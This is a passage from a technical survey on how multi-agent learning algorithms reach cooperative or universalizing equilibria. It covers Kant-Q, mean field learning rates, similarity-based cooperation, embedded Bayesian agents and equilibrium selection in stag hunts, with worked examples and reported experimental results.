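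As with the choice of return in the prisoner's dilemma, whether the system universalizes here depends on a training detail rather than the stated goal. The game and control versions have the same cost function *f*, which has no term rewarding cooperation. They differ in how fast the population estimate changes and whether it reflects what would happen if everyone did the same thing. An engineer could choose both for reasons of speed or memory and unintentionally decide whether 99% of the agents end up in state 0 or state 1.

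### Intermediate rates and continuous spaces

The theory above concerns ratios that tend to zero or infinity. An, Lu and colleagues (2024) analyzed the original algorithm at every fixed ratio in *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?* Their error measure combines the table's distance from the nearest resting point with the distance of μ from the distribution that the current table would produce. Under their conditions, this combined error shrinks by a constant factor at each step until only an error proportional to ρ_Q remains.

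One demanding condition is that more than half of the probability of where an agent goes next must follow a pattern that is the same whatever state the agent is in. The theorem also doesn't identify which resting point the process approaches if there are several. An and colleagues illustrate how the rates might select one with a pair of equations for two numbers, *Q* and μ, that do not come from a game. The equations have two stable solutions, and simulations from different starting points reached one when *Q* changed a thousand times faster than μ and the other when μ changed a thousand times faster than *Q*. In a mean field game with a single distribution, all the resting points are Nash equilibria, so selection among them cannot by itself explain how learning reaches a social optimum that is not one of them.

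Their control experiment, on a slightly modified version of the problem on a line, is consistent with the explanation that the agent sees its own effect. They set ρ_μ to 0.5, so the agent's latest state made up half of the estimate. At intermediate ratios of 10, 1 and 0.1, the learned costs seemed to settle between those of the game and the control problem. An and colleagues did not identify these limits. Carmona and colleagues define games that lie between the two problems, in which each player's cost is a weighted mixture of an individual and a social part. Neither paper shows that intermediate learning rates solve these games.

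Fouque, Laurière and Zhang (2025) extended the corrected method to continuous states and actions in *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control*. They replaced the table with a critic network that estimates costs and an actor network that chooses actions, so the method has three learning rates, including one for the population estimate. The population estimate must change most slowly of the three for the game and fastest for control. They could not keep a separate distribution for every action in a continuous space, so they divided the states and actions into bins and kept one distribution per bin. In a two-dimensional test, this gave a much better estimate of the optimal population than their earlier method without bins. Their convergence proof assumes that the learning dynamics have a unique stable resting point, and it covers critics linear in their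 parameters, which most neural networks are not.

Fouque and colleagues also study large numbers of groups that compete with one another but whose members cooperate. This cooperation helps less when each group is a smaller share of the population. Suppose that *k* equally large groups share the resource of the earlier example, and each chooses the policy that is best for its members, taking the other groups' policies as given. In equilibrium, a fraction *k*/(*k* + 1) of all agents use the resource. With one group, this fraction is the optimal 1/2, and the average payoff is 0.25. With two groups, two thirds of agents use the resource and the average payoff is 0.22. With ten groups, 91% use it and the average payoff is 0.08. As the number of groups grows, the outcome approaches the Nash equilibrium of the original game, even though every agent follows the best common policy for its group.

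## Learning algorithms built on the assumption that others act alike

The corrected mean field algorithm succeeds because it estimates what would happen if everyone took a given action. In a smaller group, agents can learn this from experience, as long as they sometimes all act alike. Bharadwaj and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea, Kant-Q, in which each agent assumes that the others will match its choice. Other researchers have designed agents that first find out how similar the others are to them, either from a similarity score or from the history of play. Both approaches can produce cooperation among copies, but their results differ greatly against an agent that always defects.

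### Learning only when all actions agree

An ordinary Q-learner estimates values only for its own actions, and in the prisoner's dilemma it learns to defect. Friend-Q, an older algorithm, estimates a value for every combination of the agents' actions. Each agent assumes that the others will help bring about the combination that has the highest value for it, so it defects, assuming that its partner will cooperate. Kant-Q considers only the combinations in which everyone takes the same action, and mutual cooperation is the better of the two.

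The agents don't know the payoffs in advance. On each step, every agent does the following:

1. It takes the action with the highest value in its table for the current state *s*, or, with probability ε, a random action.
2. It observes its own reward *r*, the next state *s*′ and a match bit, which is 1 if all agents took the same action and 0 otherwise.
3. If the match bit is 1, it moves the value of its action *a* in state *s* toward *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, ·). If the bit is 0, it leaves its table alone.

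An agent never sees the others' rewards or tables, and it learns nothing about their individual actions beyond the match bit.

An agent updates its Q-values only on steps where all agents took the same action *a*, so the reward and next state are those that follow when everyone takes *a* in state *s*. These updates are the same as those in a single-agent problem where choosing *a* means that everyone chooses *a*. Changes in the other agents' behavior affect how often the agent updates each Q-value, but not the rewards or transitions of this single-agent problem. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning therefore applies.

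Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that in a symmetric Markov game every agent's table converges to the same limit, even though the agents start from different random values. The proof requires that they keep updating every entry and that their step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Choosing the best action in each state of the limiting table gives a simple Kantian equilibrium, the best deterministic policy for everyone to follow. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, the limiting value of cooperating is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 in every state, while the value of defecting once and then cooperating is 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28.

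Even if the tables converge, agents may fail to coordinate when two common actions are exactly equally good. Their estimates can keep swapping order, so that different agents favor different actions. Istrate describes a game with two actions for which both players get 5 if they choose the same one. If they choose different ones, one player gets 1 and the other gets 2, which is worse for both than any other outcome. Such failures are more likely with more players. If five players choose at random between two equally good actions, the probability that they all agree is 1/16.

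### Why the agents share a random seed

A Kant-Q agent learns only from matching actions, so the agents must sometimes all try the same one. If *N* agents explore independently among *m* actions, the probability that they all try a given action that none of them currently favors is (ε/*m*)^*N* per step. For two agents in the prisoner's dilemma with ε = 0.5, this probability is 1 in 16. With eight actions and the same ε, it is about one in a million for five agents and about 10⁻²⁴¹ for 200 agents.

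Bharadwaj and colleagues solve this by having the agents agree on a random seed before training. Each agent then draws its training actions from its own copy of the same random number generator, so all agents take the same action at every step without communicating. After a fixed number of steps, they stop exploring and follow their tables. The number of steps needed to guarantee a good result now grows only with a power of log *N*, where *N* is the number of agents.

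The shared seed also makes the match bit redundant, because the bit is always 1. Kant-Q then updates in the same way as an ordinary Q-learner that explores with the same seed, so universalization comes entirely from how the agents explore. They learn a cooperative policy because, during training, they never experience what happens when one of them acts differently.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the fishery

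The prisoner's dilemma experiment is the one that tests the match bit, because its two agents did not share a seed. They explored independently for 300,000 steps, with the previous round's pair of actions as the state. In all five runs, both Kant-Q agents learned to always cooperate. Q-learners that each received the team's average reward also cooperated, while ordinary Q-learners and Friend-Q agents learned to always defect.

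The larger experiment uses a simplified version of GovSim, an environment that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* to test whether language models can sustain a common resource. A lake holds up to 20 tons of fish per agent. Each month, every agent requests one of eight amounts between 0 and 50 tons. If the requests exceed the stock, the agents empty the lake. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity, but the fishery collapses permanently if less than one ton per agent is left. Under the best common policy, each agent takes 10 tons a month from a full lake, which then refills, and catches 120 tons over 12 months.

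The table gives the results after a million training steps, averaged over five runs. Equality is 1 when all agents catch the same total and falls as their catches diverge. Over-use is the share of individual monthly catches that exceed the sustainable amount.

| Agents | Algorithm | Months survived | Tons per agent | Equality | Over-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Kant-Q, shared seed | 12.0 | 120 | 1.00 | 0% |
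| 5 | Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4 | 50 | 0.95 | 62% |
| 5 | Ordinary Q-learning | 1.0 | 20 | 0.90 | 99% |
| 5 | Friend-Q | 1.0 | 20 | 0.90 | 99% |
| 5 | Team reward, ε = 0.5 | 12.0 | 2 | 0.84 | 0% |
| 5 | Team reward, ε = 0.1 | 12.0 | 113 | 0.70 | 16% |
| 200 | Kant-Q, shared seed | 12.0 | 120 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 200 | Kant-Q, independent exploration | 1.0 | 20 | 0.61 | 64% |
| 200 | Ordinary Q-learning | 1.0 | 20 | 0.87 | 99% |
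| 200 | Team reward, ε = 0.5 | 5.4 | 48 | 0.59 | 52% |
| 200 | Team reward, ε = 0.1 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.74 | 79% |

Kant-Q found the best common policy for both group sizes when its agents shared a random seed, but it failed even with five agents when they explored independently, so its success was mostly due to the shared seed. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the seed only to Kant-Q. Ordinary Q-learners with the same seed would have learned the same policy, so the comparison between the two algorithms measures the benefit of exploring together.

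The five team-reward learners with ε = 0.1 caught nearly as much as the Kant-Q agents but divided the catch unequally. Their separate tables allowed some to fish while others held back, much as separate networks trained on a summed reward can divide that reward unevenly.

The team learners' strange results at ε = 0.5 probably come from their own exploration. A random request averages about 21 tons, so five agents exploring half the time request about 53 tons a month at random, more than the 50 that a full lake can replace. The best deliberate catch during training is then close to zero, and the agents kept fishing at that level after the random requests stopped. With 200 agents, team learning failed to sustain the lake for the full year at either exploration rate, perhaps because each agent's effect on the average reward was too small to detect.

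### Where Kant-Q stops working

Kant-Q needs a symmetric game and a state that all agents observe in the same way. In the usual repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, each player records the last round as "my action, your action", so two agents with the same policy may act differently. For example, suppose both play tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous action. If one cooperated and the other defected, they swap actions in the next round. Kant-Q has no table entry for mismatched actions. Bharadwaj and colleagues regard universalizing policies instead of actions as the main open problem. They also propose an extension to Roemer's Kantian equilibria for unlike agents, but these equilibria require continuous actions.

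The restriction to deterministic policies can also lower payoffs. In a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter that Istrate analyzes, 20 people may each submit their name for a prize, but someone wins only if exactly one person does. If everyone submits or nobody does, nobody wins, so a Kant-Q table would give both actions a value of 0. If each person instead submits with probability 1/20, someone wins 38% of the time. But Istrate proves that even in two-player symmetric games, it is NP-hard to decide whether any randomized common policy reaches a given payoff, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case.

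Kant-Q's assumption that the other agent acts alike fails against an agent that always defects. Kant-Q can then update only the value of defection, because the two agents never both cooperate, and its behavior depends on its initial values. If cooperation starts at 1, the value of defection rises to 10, the return from defecting together forever, and the agent ends up defecting. If cooperation starts at 20, the value of defection settles at 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, and the agent keeps cooperating for a payoff of 0. The agents in the experiments had initial values between 0 and 1, so they would have ended up defecting, but only by luck. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest testing whether the other agents reason in the same way and playing a best response if they don't.

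Istrate cites a more general objection from the philosopher Jon Elster, that choosing as if others will follow is a form of "magical thinking" because one person's choice does not control anyone else's. The objection is weaker for software. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that interacting AI agents can run the same source code, in which case they literally share a line of reasoning. Even separately initialized Kant-Q agents come to act alike if they all run the algorithm and there are no ties. Whether the assumption is reasonable therefore depends on what the other agents are running, which Kant-Q cannot check.

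### Cooperating with similar policies

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies a setting in which two people each submit a policy to play a single round of a game. Before acting, each policy receives a number, usually noisy, that measures how much the two policies differ. The two people's choice of policies is itself an ordinary game between them, and one can look for its Nash equilibria.

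Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff and cooperating adds 3 to the other player's. Each player chooses only a threshold, and their policy cooperates if the difference it is given is no greater than that threshold. The difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate and each player gets 3.

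Suppose one player lowers their threshold from 1 to 0.9. Both policies now observe a difference of 0.1 plus noise. The deviating player's policy defects 20% of the time, which raises their payoff by 0.2, but the other policy defects 10% of the time, which lowers that payoff by 0.3. The deviation reduces the player's payoff by 0.1, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Each player cooperates out of self-interest, because a policy that defects more also appears less similar to the other player's policy, which then defects more.

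How much cooperation this supports depends on the payoffs and the noise. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, where a lone defector gets 5, the same deviation from mutual cooperation would earn a player more points. With the same noise, the most cooperative equilibrium in threshold policies has a threshold of 2/3. Both players then cooperate two thirds of the time and average about 2.56 points.

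Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable measure of difference can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. This includes very unequal outcomes, so the result alone doesn't predict what the agents will do. A second theorem covers symmetric games in which each player's action adds a separate amount to each payoff. It requires, among other things, that a policy looks most similar to its own copy. Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff, because a player who got less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

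One experiment tested whether neural networks can learn such equilibria in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating means approximating a complicated function. Each network gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. Two networks took turns improving their play against each other. Across 26 runs from random starting points, this generally led to mutual defection. The best reply to a partner that doesn't yet respond to similarity is to defect, so neither network benefits from being the first to respond to it.

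The researchers then pretrained each network to do well both against its own copy (the common-policy objective) and against randomly generated policies. After pretraining, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, with an average payoff of about −2.77 across all 28. The networks had cooperated almost fully at the end of pretraining but cooperated less once they trained against each other. They had also learned only to tell copies from random policies, which may not prepare them for a trained, uncooperative opponent.

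These agents need a similarity score they can trust, but they don't have to assume that others are like them. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator might supply the score, or that agents might see that the same code produced both policies. Similar code is useful evidence only if it leads to similar choices in the game being played.

### An agent's own choice as evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes embedded Bayesian agents, which hold probabilistic beliefs about which "universe" they are in. A universe is a complete hypothesis about how the agent and everything around it behave. Embedded agents update their beliefs on their own actions as well as on what they observe, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent updates only on what it observes. If an embedded agent thinks its partner may be a copy of itself, its own decision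 to cooperate is evidence that the partner will cooperate too.

This is evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own action as evidence about the world and chooses the action with the best expected outcome given that evidence. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes, so it defects even against an identical copy. The embedded agents don't need to believe that their choice influences their partner's, which answers Elster's objection. The program they share is a common cause of both choices.

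Meulemans and colleagues analyze this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where defecting adds 1 to an agent's own payoff and cooperating adds 2 to its partner's. The agents care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an identical copy and 1 − α to it being an unrelated agent drawn from some prior over policies. If the partner is a copy with probability *q*, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 unit of payoff but raises the expected benefit from its partner by 2*q*, so cooperating is worthwhile when *q* exceeds 1/2.

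Two identical agents always make the same choice, so every round adds to the evidence that they are copies. Let *m*ₖ be the prior probability that an unrelated agent would have defected in each of the first *k* rounds against a defector. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the odds in favor of a copy are

α : (1 − α) *m*ₖ.

With α = 0.2, both agents defect until *m*ₖ falls below 1/4 and cooperate from then on. But if a quarter or more of the prior weight belongs to agents that would defect forever, *m*ₖ never falls that far, and the two copies defect forever. The same learning rule can thus end in cooperation or defection, depending on how the designer set the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

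Such an agent would lose very little against a constant defector. It would defect at first, then cooperate once it was confident enough that its partner was a copy, but the partner would defect. Identical deterministic policies always act the same way after the same history, so this one mismatch would show that the partner wasn't a copy, and the agent would go back to defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium to describe where such learning leads. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its choice reveals about the others, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies if each agent believes that the other will cooperate if and only if it does itself. An embedded equilibrium replaces these private beliefs with a commonly known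 account of what the others would do if an agent acted differently. If the others' policies are held fixed in that account, as in a Nash equilibrium, an agent compares *V*(*x*, *x*) with *V*(*z*, *x*). If the others are treated as exact copies, the agent universalizes, comparing *V*(*x*, *x*) with *V*(*z*, *z*).

Their main convergence theorem concerns infinitely repeated games in which agents see each other's actions and know their own payoffs. Each agent's initial beliefs must give positive probability to the true universe and must not rule out any action in advance. For every ε > 0, with probability greater than 1 − ε, play then reaches an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium in finite time and stays there, with each agent's predictions within ε of the truth. If all agents also start with the same beliefs, their behavior comes close to that of an ε-embedded equilibrium.

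It is hard to ensure that an agent's hypotheses include the true universe, because that universe contains other agents that are forming beliefs about the first one. Adding a hypothesis about a partner changes how the agent acts, so the partner then needs a new hypothesis too. Meulemans and colleagues construct a set of hypotheses that includes the agents who reason with it, but those agents are idealized.

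The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agents do well. When agents must learn the rewards too, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. An agent that is convinced every alternative would be disastrous never tries one, and so never discovers its mistake. How well the agents do therefore depends heavily on their initial beliefs and how much they explore. The subjective version of the Nash equilibrium has the same problem, so it isn't specific to evidential reasoning.

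### Asking language models to universalize

Researchers have tried a simpler method with language models by putting the universalization argument in the prompt. In the original GovSim, five instances of the same model share a lake, a pasture or a river and can negotiate between rounds. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues found that all but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and the best had a survival rate below 54%. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, agents that reasoned by universalization did significantly better.

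The wording of the prompt makes this hard to interpret. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the prompt tells each agent that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a certain amount, and gives that amount as a number. An agent could therefore do better because it considered what would happen if everyone acted alike, or because it now knew the sustainable catch. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tests methods for coordinating language-model agents in GovSim and leaves the prompt out for a related reason: it supplies reasoning that the methods should produce themselves.

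In *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, Samoylenko (2026) compared agents prompted with Kantian principles to agents told to maximize their own payoffs, in a game where agents draw on limited shared computing resources. Language models could reproduce Kantian reasoning to some extent, but the results depended on how the prompt described the Kantian agent. Weaker models sometimes appeared more effective, which is hard to explain if the prompts work mainly by improving strategic reasoning.

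## Which equilibrium shared learning reaches in stag hunts and coordination games

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, following the own-reward gradient leads to defection from every starting point. The stag hunt is a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other. Its outcome is harder to predict because hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both stable. A proof that an algorithm converges to a Nash equilibrium is of limited use here, since one equilibrium may give four times the reward of the other.

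### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Each hunter gets *a* if both hunt stag and *d* if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one who hunts hare gets *b* and the one who hunts stag gets *c*. The game is a stag hunt when *a* > *b* ≥ *d* > *c*. In the example so far, *a* = 4, *b* = 3, *c* = −10 and *d* = 1.

Game theorists compare such equilibria by two criteria that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, define them as follows for symmetric games with two actions:

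- Stag is payoff-dominant if *a* > *d*, so that both players are better off there.
- Stag is risk-dominant if *a* − *b* > *d* − *c*. Hare is risk-dominant if the inequality is reversed.

The differences in the second definition are what a player loses by deviating alone from each equilibrium. In the example, a hunter loses *a* − *b* = 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and *d* − *c* = 11 by leaving the hare equilibrium. Hare is therefore risk-dominant, although stag is payoff-dominant. The risk-dominant action is also the better reply to a partner who chooses each action with equal probability. Against such a partner, stag averages −3 and hare averages 2.

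Mohammadi and colleagues also use the maximin criterion, which selects the action with the better worst case. In the example, that action is hare. Maximin and risk dominance can select different actions. If *a* were 20 and *c* were 0, stag would be risk-dominant, but hare would still have the better worst case. None of these criteria distinguishes between equally good conventions, such as driving on the left or on the right.

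### The starting point that leads to stag

Suppose both hunters are copies of one policy that hunts stag with probability *p*. The expected return to a player who hunts stag with probability *x*, when the partner does so with probability *y*, is

*V*(*x*, *y*) = *axy* + *cx*(1 − *y*) + *b*(1 − *x*)*y* + *d*(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*).

The own-reward gradient at *x* = *y* = *p* is

∂₁*V* = (*a* − *b* + *d* − *c*)*p* − (*d* − *c*).

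This is positive when *p* exceeds

(*d* − *c*) / (*a* − *b* + *d* − *c*).

Each update moves *p* away from this threshold, so training ends at stag if *p* starts above it and at hare if *p* starts below it. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which training reaches that equilibrium. In the example the threshold is 11/12, so the basin of stag covers only the top twelfth of the range of *p*.

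The common-policy objective is

*V*(*p*, *p*) = *ap*² + (*b* + *c*)*p*(1 − *p*) + *d*(1 − *p*)².

Its derivative is 2(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*)*p* − (2*d* − *b* − *c*), which is positive when *p* exceeds

(2*d* − *b* − *c*) / (2(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*)).

In the example this is 9/24, or 3/8. The table shows what happens from three starting points.

| Starting *p* | Return to each copy | Own-reward gradient | Common-policy gradient |
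|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.32 | −8.6, ends at hare | −4.2, ends at hare |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −5.0, ends at hare | +3.0, ends at stag |
| 0.95 | 3.28 | +0.4, ends at stag | +13.8, ends at stag |

When both actions start with probability 1/2, the own-reward gradient leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, because its threshold is below 1/2 exactly when *a* − *b* > *d* − *c*. From the same start, the common-policy gradient leads to the payoff-dominant equilibrium, because its threshold is below 1/2 exactly when *a* > *d*.

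Gradient ascent on the common-policy objective can still stop at hare. In the example, *V*(*p*, *p*) = 12*p*² − 9*p* + 1. This is 1 when both agents always hunt hare, falls to about −0.69 at *p* = 3/8, and rises to 4 when both always hunt stag. If the policy starts at *p* = 0.2, below the minimum at 3/8, small uphill steps take it back to hare. A global search compares the value of every common policy, so it finds the maximum at stag. Kant-Q also selects stag, since it compares only the two outcomes in which both agents act alike. Universalization as a criterion therefore always favors stag, but a network trained on it by gradient ascent may never reach stag.

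How often a uniform initial policy hunts stag also depends on how the engineer lists the actions. Suppose the players can also hunt rabbit, which has the same payoffs as hare. A uniform policy over the three actions hunts stag a third of the time. That is below 3/8, so even the common-policy gradient now leads away from stag. In larger games, where hunting stag takes a long sequence of well-timed moves, a randomly initialized network may almost never do it.

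### Agents that value their partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, kept the game as it was and changed what the agents maximize. An agent with prosociality α maximizes 1 − α times its own reward plus α times its partner's. It prefers stag when the partner's probability of hunting stag exceeds

((*d* − *c*) − α(*b* − *c*)) / (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*).

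This is the own-reward threshold when α = 0 (11/12 in the example) and the common-policy threshold when α = 1/2 (3/8), consistent with the earlier result that averaging the rewards restores the common-policy gradient in a symmetric game. The threshold falls as α rises because an agent that hunts hare while its partner hunts stag leaves the partner with −10, and a prosocial agent counts part of that loss. Once α reaches 11/13, stag is at least as good as hare whatever the partner does.

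Their main theorem is that making only one of two agents prosocial enlarges the basin of stag. The size of the effect is easy to work out for two separate learners that start at the same *p* and take exact gradient steps of equal size. The threshold is about 0.92 if both are selfish, 0.65 if one has α = 1/2, and 0.375 if both do. Both learners end at the same equilibrium, so the prosocial agent can increase its own payoff by giving weight to its partner's payoff.

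In experiments with policy-gradient learners, making one agent in a pair prosocial helped nearly as much as making both prosocial. Prosocial rewards also helped in more complicated games, including a version of Atari Pong that the agents learned from raw pixels. Rallies in this version had no length limit, but the longer a rally lasted, the more a player lost if its partner missed.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also found several situations in which prosocial rewards did little. In the weak-link game, five players each choose an effort level, and the lowest effort determines how well the project goes. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial, probably because a player who works harder alone usually benefits nobody while another player's effort is still the lowest. When five agents played the stag hunt on a network, making one agent prosocial had little effect if all the agents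 were connected to each other, but a large effect if the network was star-shaped and that agent was at the center.

Exploration was the obstacle in the grid version of the stag hunt. The stag walks toward the nearest agent, and a randomly moving agent usually runs into it alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away. Making only one agent prosocial therefore brought little benefit. When the stag ran away instead, the agents never learned to hunt it because they almost never reached it at the same moment by chance.

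Prosociality has disadvantages outside the stag hunt as well. In a social dilemma, a selfish partner can exploit a prosocial agent, and an agent does better by being selfish if its partner doesn't adapt.

### Randomizing the rewards

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, asked how often ordinary training finds stag at all. They considered two policies that learn by playing each other, with starting probabilities drawn independently and uniformly. If ε = (*a* − *b*)/(*d* − *c*) is less than 1, the chance of ending at stag is at most

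(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²).

With the payoffs of the example, ε is 1/11 and the bound is 23/144, or about 16%. This is the chance that at least one policy starts above 11/12, since both learn to hunt hare if neither does. The true chance that both learn to hunt stag is lower. With exact gradient steps of equal size, they do so only if their starting probabilities average more than 11/12, which has a 1/72 chance. A single shared policy with a uniform start has a 1/12 chance of learning to hunt stag, because its copies always start at the same place. On the common-policy objective, its chance is 5/8.

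Tang and colleagues then ran PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, with payoffs for hunting stag alone that ranged from −5 to −100. PPO rarely reached the equilibrium where the agents hunt stag, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

Their remedy, reward randomization, trains policies on many games with the same actions but random payoffs. It then tests every resulting pair of policies in the original game, keeps the best pair, and trains it further there. If each payoff is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance that *N* runs all miss stag is at most 0.6^*N*, or about 0.6% for ten runs. This bound holds however dangerous it is to hunt alone. The method works as a rough global search, in which the random games supply varied candidates and the comparison in the original game selects the equilibrium.

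The paper also tests the method on larger games, including Monster-Hunt, where two agents on a small grid each get 5 for catching a monster together, lose 2 for meeting it alone, and get 2 for eating an apple. By randomizing these three rewards, the method found policies in which the agents first meet and then walk to the monster side by side. It outperformed six alternatives, including training on a shared reward.

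In a two-player version of the online game Agar.io, players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones, so a player that comes close enough to cooperate may be eaten by its partner. In the harder of two settings, reward randomization followed by further training earned 8.9 points, compared with 3.3 for an equally large set of ordinary training runs. The best candidate policy came from agents trained with individual rewards and no reward for eating each other. With a shared reward and the usual bonus for eating, the smaller agent learned to wait in a corner until its partner ate it. Sharing rewards made the agents value each other's gains but didn't lead to the most productive way of hunting. These results come from three random seeds per method.

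### Selection by occasional mistakes

In all the cases above, learning stays in whichever basin it enters. If agents keep making occasional mistakes, however, the group can move between equilibria, and its starting point stops mattering in the long run. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the group spends there stays above zero as the error rate goes to zero.

When agents choose best replies but occasionally err, learning favors the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is hare in the example. Suppose 120 agents play the game in random pairs. At each step, one agent reconsiders and picks the best reply to the current mix, but errs with a small probability. If everyone hunts hare, at least 110 agents must err before stag becomes a best reply, because the threshold share of stag hunters is 11/12. If everyone hunts stag, 10 errors are enough to make hare a best reply.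 As the error rate shrinks, the time spent at stag relative to hare falls roughly in proportion to the hundredth power of the error rate.

Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended such results to games that unfold over time. In their method, the agents learn the long-run value of each joint action in each state, then apply a selection rule for one-shot games to those values. The rule determines which equilibrium the agents reach.

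One rule they tested is log-linear learning, a noisy best response in which mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. In a one-shot stag hunt it selects hare whenever *d* − *c* exceeds *a* − *b*, so it also favors the risk-dominant equilibrium. The other rule, by Marden and colleagues, gives each agent a mood. A content agent repeats its last action and only rarely experiments. When anything changes, the higher an agent's reward, the more likely it is to become content again. A discontent agent acts at random. Joint actions with a high total reward therefore last longest.

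One comparison of the two learning rules used a two-stage stag hunt in which the players got 3.75 each if both chose stag in both stages, and 1 each if both hunted hare. Over 100 runs of 10,000 iterations, play concentrated on hare under log-linear learning and on stag under the rule of Marden and colleagues. The only difference between the two cases was how the agents responded and erred.

The rule of Marden and colleagues maximizes total reward, so it can favor an outcome in which one player gets everything. Separate networks trained on a summed reward can do the same. The selected outcome need not be an equilibrium, although a related rule selects only Nash equilibria. Agents must also observe one another's actions. The guarantees hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long selection takes.

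### Anticipating what the partner will learn

An agent can also take into account how its own behavior changes what its partner learns. Suppose that each hunter in the example expects the other to take a gradient step of size η. When the agent hunts stag with probability *x*, its partner's gradient is 12*x* − 11. Raising *x* slightly therefore raises the partner's next probability of hunting stag by 12η times as much. The agent gains from this at the rate ∂₂*V* = 12*p* + 2, so its update has an extra term:

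12η(12*p* + 2).

The common-policy gradient adds all of ∂₂*V* to the own-reward gradient, while the opponent-aware update adds the fraction 12η of it. With η = 0.01, the opponent-aware update lowers the threshold from 0.92 to 0.80. The similarity does not extend to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that cooperates more makes defection slightly more profitable for its partner, so the opponent-aware term favors defection. The updates differ because universalization counts the full effect of everyone else's change in any game, while an opponent-aware learner counts only the change its own behavior will cause.

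Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, tested Meta-MAPG, an algorithm that accounts for the future updates of both the agent and its peers. They trained two separate policies on a stag hunt from a grid of 441 starting points. The share of runs that ended in cooperation rose from 27.0% with the ordinary policy gradient to 42.6% with Meta-MAPG. The additional cooperative runs were concentrated at starting points near the boundary between the ordinary gradient's basins of attraction.

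The gain came entirely from anticipating the partner's learning. In 100 paired runs, an algorithm that anticipated only the agent's own future updates succeeded 27% of the time, the same as the ordinary gradient, while one that anticipated only the partner's updates succeeded 42% of the time. Giving the correction for the partner's updates more weight raised the cooperative share of the grid to 62.8%. Taking larger steps with the ordinary gradient didn't help.

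The starting point still determines which equilibrium this method reaches, but the correction moves the boundary between the basins of attraction. If the correction stays on, learning can also settle slightly away from the true equilibrium, so Shcherbinin and colleagues propose switching it off once the policies are inside the right basin. Switching it off did not reduce success in the stag hunt, where the success rate was 42.5% with the switch and 41.25% without it.

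There is little evidence that the method works for neural networks. The researchers tried it on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup together. In a kitchen where neither cook could make soup alone, the median score over 25 runs was zero for every algorithm. The version that anticipated only the partner's learning had the highest mean score, but nearly all of it came from a single successful run.

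### Risk-seeking and risk-averse learners

Learners may also care about how uncertain a payoff is. Mohammadi and colleagues replace the expected payoff of an action with

(1/β) log E[exp(β*R*)],

where *R* is the random payoff. A positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes, a negative β gives extra weight to bad ones, and as β approaches zero the formula becomes the ordinary average. They proved that if one equilibrium is payoff-dominant and the other is maximin, there is a single critical value of β. Above it, noisy best response in a large population selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and below it the maximin one. If the same equilibrium is better on both counts, the population selects it whatever its attitude to risk.

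In the running example, the critical value of β is about 0.38 if mistakes are equally likely however much reward they lose. Selecting stag in this way takes a good deal of optimism. An agent with that β values a coin toss between 4 and −10 at about 2.2, although the average outcome is −3.

Optimism can also help teams whose members all receive the same reward. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses relative overgeneralization, in which agents settle on a poor equilibrium because they adapt too cautiously to partners whose behavior is still noisy. An action that is excellent with a competent partner can look bad while the partner is exploring. On cooperative benchmarks, the paper's risk-seeking learners coordinated more reliably than risk-neutral ones.

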